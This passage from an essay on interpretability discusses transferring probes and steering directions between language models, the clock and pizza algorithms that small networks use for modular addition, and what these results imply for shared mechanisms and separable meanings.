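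Steering gave similarly uneven results. For the Gemma-2 pair, subtracting average activations gave a direction from English to each of several European languages. The models were then steered on 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. Directions taken from the other model worked about as well as the model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. All of these models were paired with models from the same family that shared their vocabulary and training data, which makes transfer easier than it would be between families.

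### Reading a concept and changing it

One can use a direction to read a concept from a model's activations or to steer the model. In the earlier sparrow example, reading the logit of "hunts" in B and raising only that logit required different directions. The way to transfer a direction from A to B therefore depends on its use. A steering direction transfers through the map from A to B, while a probe, which scores each activation vector, transfers through the transpose of the map from B to A.

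Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering across one model each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted maps between the models on neutral Wikipedia text, without concept labels, then used them to move probes and steering directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between every pair of models. They compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so that a direction would not look better just because it was applied more strongly.

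Across two concepts and six ordered pairs of models, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering direction kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own direction. The probe kept a larger share than the steering direction in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

The percentages for probes overstate how well they transfer. They are based on the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If the target's own probe reaches 0.97 and the transferred one reaches 0.90, the transferred probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85 per cent, of the above-chance performance. But if we measure the distance between the two groups of scores in standard deviations, it keeps only about 68 per cent. On that scale, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and still did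 better than steering in nine of the twelve comparisons.

Sadeghi and Becker decided beforehand to call a use strongly shared at 80 per cent or more and weakly shared below 50 per cent. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by this rule. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than they fitted neutral text, so poor maps may have caused some of the steering failures. The result is best read as a tendency in three models.

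Within one model, a direction that detects a concept well can also be less effective at steering the model. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the mean difference, which is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. The gap between detecting and steering thus seems to depend on the concept.

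### Clocks and pizzas

Nobody fully understands how these language models work, so it is hard to say what a partly successful transfer has preserved. Small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to compare because researchers can try to work out the whole computation. A common task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a limit, like hours on a clock. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

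In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy could use different procedures. The two main procedures both begin by placing the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. For example, modulo 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 10 is at 300.

The "clock" adds the two angles. Here 300 + 90 = 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A transformer's attention mechanism can do this multiplication.

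The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and doubles its angle. A network can approximate the doubling using absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute.

| Sum | Clock's angle | Pizza's midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 30° | (0.25, 0.07), at 15° | 0.26 | 30°, so 1 |
| 7 + 6 | 30° | (−0.93, −0.25), at 195° | 0.97 | 30°, so 1 |
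| 1 + 7 | 240° | (0, 0) | 0 | None |
| 2 + 8 | 300° | (0, 0) | 0 | None |

The clock treats 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 alike. In the pizza, the logit of the correct answer is proportional to the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers, so it is much higher for 7 + 6 than for 10 + 3. The pizza cannot add opposite numbers, because 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers.

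Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on the others. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the correct answer for 32.8 per cent of sums, and three circles gave it for 91.4 per cent. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors.

Zhong and colleagues identified the pizza in a network with attention fixed at a constant value, and the clock in one with ordinary attention. When they restricted the first network to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also used a score that is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on the distance between the two inputs. It was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. As they gradually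 increased the strength of attention, networks changed from pizzas to clocks, and some seemed to combine the two. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks in these experiments arranged their numbers in circles clearly enough to count as either.

A stitching test between an ideal pizza and an ideal clock would fail before the pizza doubles the angle and pass afterward, except on sums of two numbers opposite each other on the circle. Before the doubling, the pizza's midpoints for 10 + 3 and 7 + 6 point in opposite directions. A linear map keeps them opposite, so if the clock's final layer reads one of them as 1, it must read the other as 7. Adding a constant vector doesn't help, because the constant would be the same for every sum. After the doubling, both vectors point at 30 degrees and differ only in length, so the clock's final layer could read them without any map.

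### One algorithm or several

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule that combines any two members of a set and satisfies a few conditions. Another is performing two rearrangements of five objects in a row, which always gives one of the 120 possible rearrangements. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks learn such operations by one general method, in which the network represents each member of the set by a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the member whose inverse best cancels the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and this is the clock method.

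A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. For modular addition, each set corresponds to a frequency, which is the number of trips around the circle made while counting through all the numbers. In the main network trained on rearrangements, two sets accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70 per cent, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

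Chughtai and colleagues found the general method in all the designs and groups they studied. But the networks differed in how many sets of matrices they learned, which sets they learned and in what order, even between seeds. They take this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles but differ in details, and against strong universality, in which networks have the same features and circuits.

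Correlation would not detect what such networks have in common. Suppose one network adds modulo 59 on a circle with frequency 3, and another uses a circle with frequency 17. Over all 59 numbers, every coordinate of the first circle has zero correlation with every coordinate of the second. But the circles differ only in the order of the numbers around them. Neighbours on the first are 20 apart (0, 20, 40, 1, 21 and so on), because 3 × 20 is 1 modulo 59. Neighbours on the second are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 is also 1 modulo 59.

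McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use this kind of reordering to argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and of these, only 14 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5.

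This does not work exactly for 59, which is prime, but a network can do something similar with circles. Each circle gives higher logits to a group of neighbouring candidates, and the network adds the logits from all the circles. On a circle with frequency 3, the correct answer has a logit of 1 and the next number has 0.95, so they are hard to tell apart. On a circle with frequency 17, the correct answer again has 1, but the next number has −0.24. The totals are 2 for the correct answer and 0.71 for the next number. McCracken and colleagues prove that, in a model with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks followed the same pattern.

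They compare the abstract algorithm to a standard procedure for searching a graph, which one program might implement with a linked list and another with a queue. The description is broad, but it excludes some networks that give the same answers, such as one that had memorised all 3,481 sums modulo 59 separately.

Researchers disagree about the more detailed descriptions. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions as Chughtai's. Stander's team concluded that these networks use groups of candidates, like the lists of remainders, while Chughtai's team had concluded that they multiply matrices. Some reported differences in mechanism may therefore come from how researchers interpret the networks.

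The same may be true of the clock and the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with many of the same authors, argues that the clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. The researchers examined groups of neurons that share a frequency, including those in a supposed clock network that Zhong's team had published. Just before the neurons apply their nonlinear function, their activity in both the clock and the pizza networks formed a flat disc, as expected if the network has added the two points. Two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variation in this activity.

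If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the best-known example of networks that behave the same but use different mechanisms is weaker than it seemed. But a shared disc at one stage does not remove the difference in logits that Zhong and colleagues measured. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a different shape, a torus, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The disc is a projection of the torus, so these networks are related to the others, though their activity is not the same.

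### Levels of description and separable meanings

Two networks can therefore have the same causal role under one description and different roles under another. If we accept the original account of the clock and the pizza, they compare as follows:

| Description | Clock | Pizza | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Correct sums | Correct sums | Yes |
| Overall strategy | Combines evidence from several circles | Combines evidence from several circles | Yes |
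| Operation on the two points | Adds their angles | Doubles the angle of their midpoint | No |
| Effect of the distance between inputs | None | Lowers the logit when inputs are far apart | No |

McCracken and colleagues relate such cases to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. They point out that earlier papers used "algorithm" for what a circuit does with a single frequency, while they use it for the whole network's strategy. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends partly on which meaning is intended. For these two idealised networks, specifying the meaning leaves nothing in dispute.

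This gives little support to Lormand's idea of several separable meanings. His units can vary independently, since Larry and Moe can share what mommy calls a bird without sharing [feathered flying animal], or the reverse. But a lower level of description fixes the levels above it, so two networks that carry out exactly the same operations on the same inputs must also share an overall strategy and give the same answers. Higher levels describe the same computation in less detail, so finding that two networks are the same at one level and different at another mostly shows that the original question was underspecified.

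The parts of a feature are better candidates for units, because features can match on the input or output side without matching on the other, however precisely we describe the two sides. The results on transferring directions also support this, but more weakly, because probes nearly always transferred better than steering directions and imperfect maps may explain some of the gap.

A network can also use the same mechanism for different subject matter. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses work by Feucht and colleagues on a Llama model that uses one set of circles for several kinds of addition, including ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. Months and numbers share a procedure, but "August" does not refer to the number 8. The paper also notes that researchers may use one label for several internal representations that have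 slightly different contents but roughly the same role.

Two properties can vary independently without either being a meaning. What activates a "bird" feature is at least similar to one of Lormand's rough tests, because it determines when the model treats something as a bird. The frequency of a circle is not similar to such a test, because it affects how a network adds 10 and 3 but not what counts as 10.
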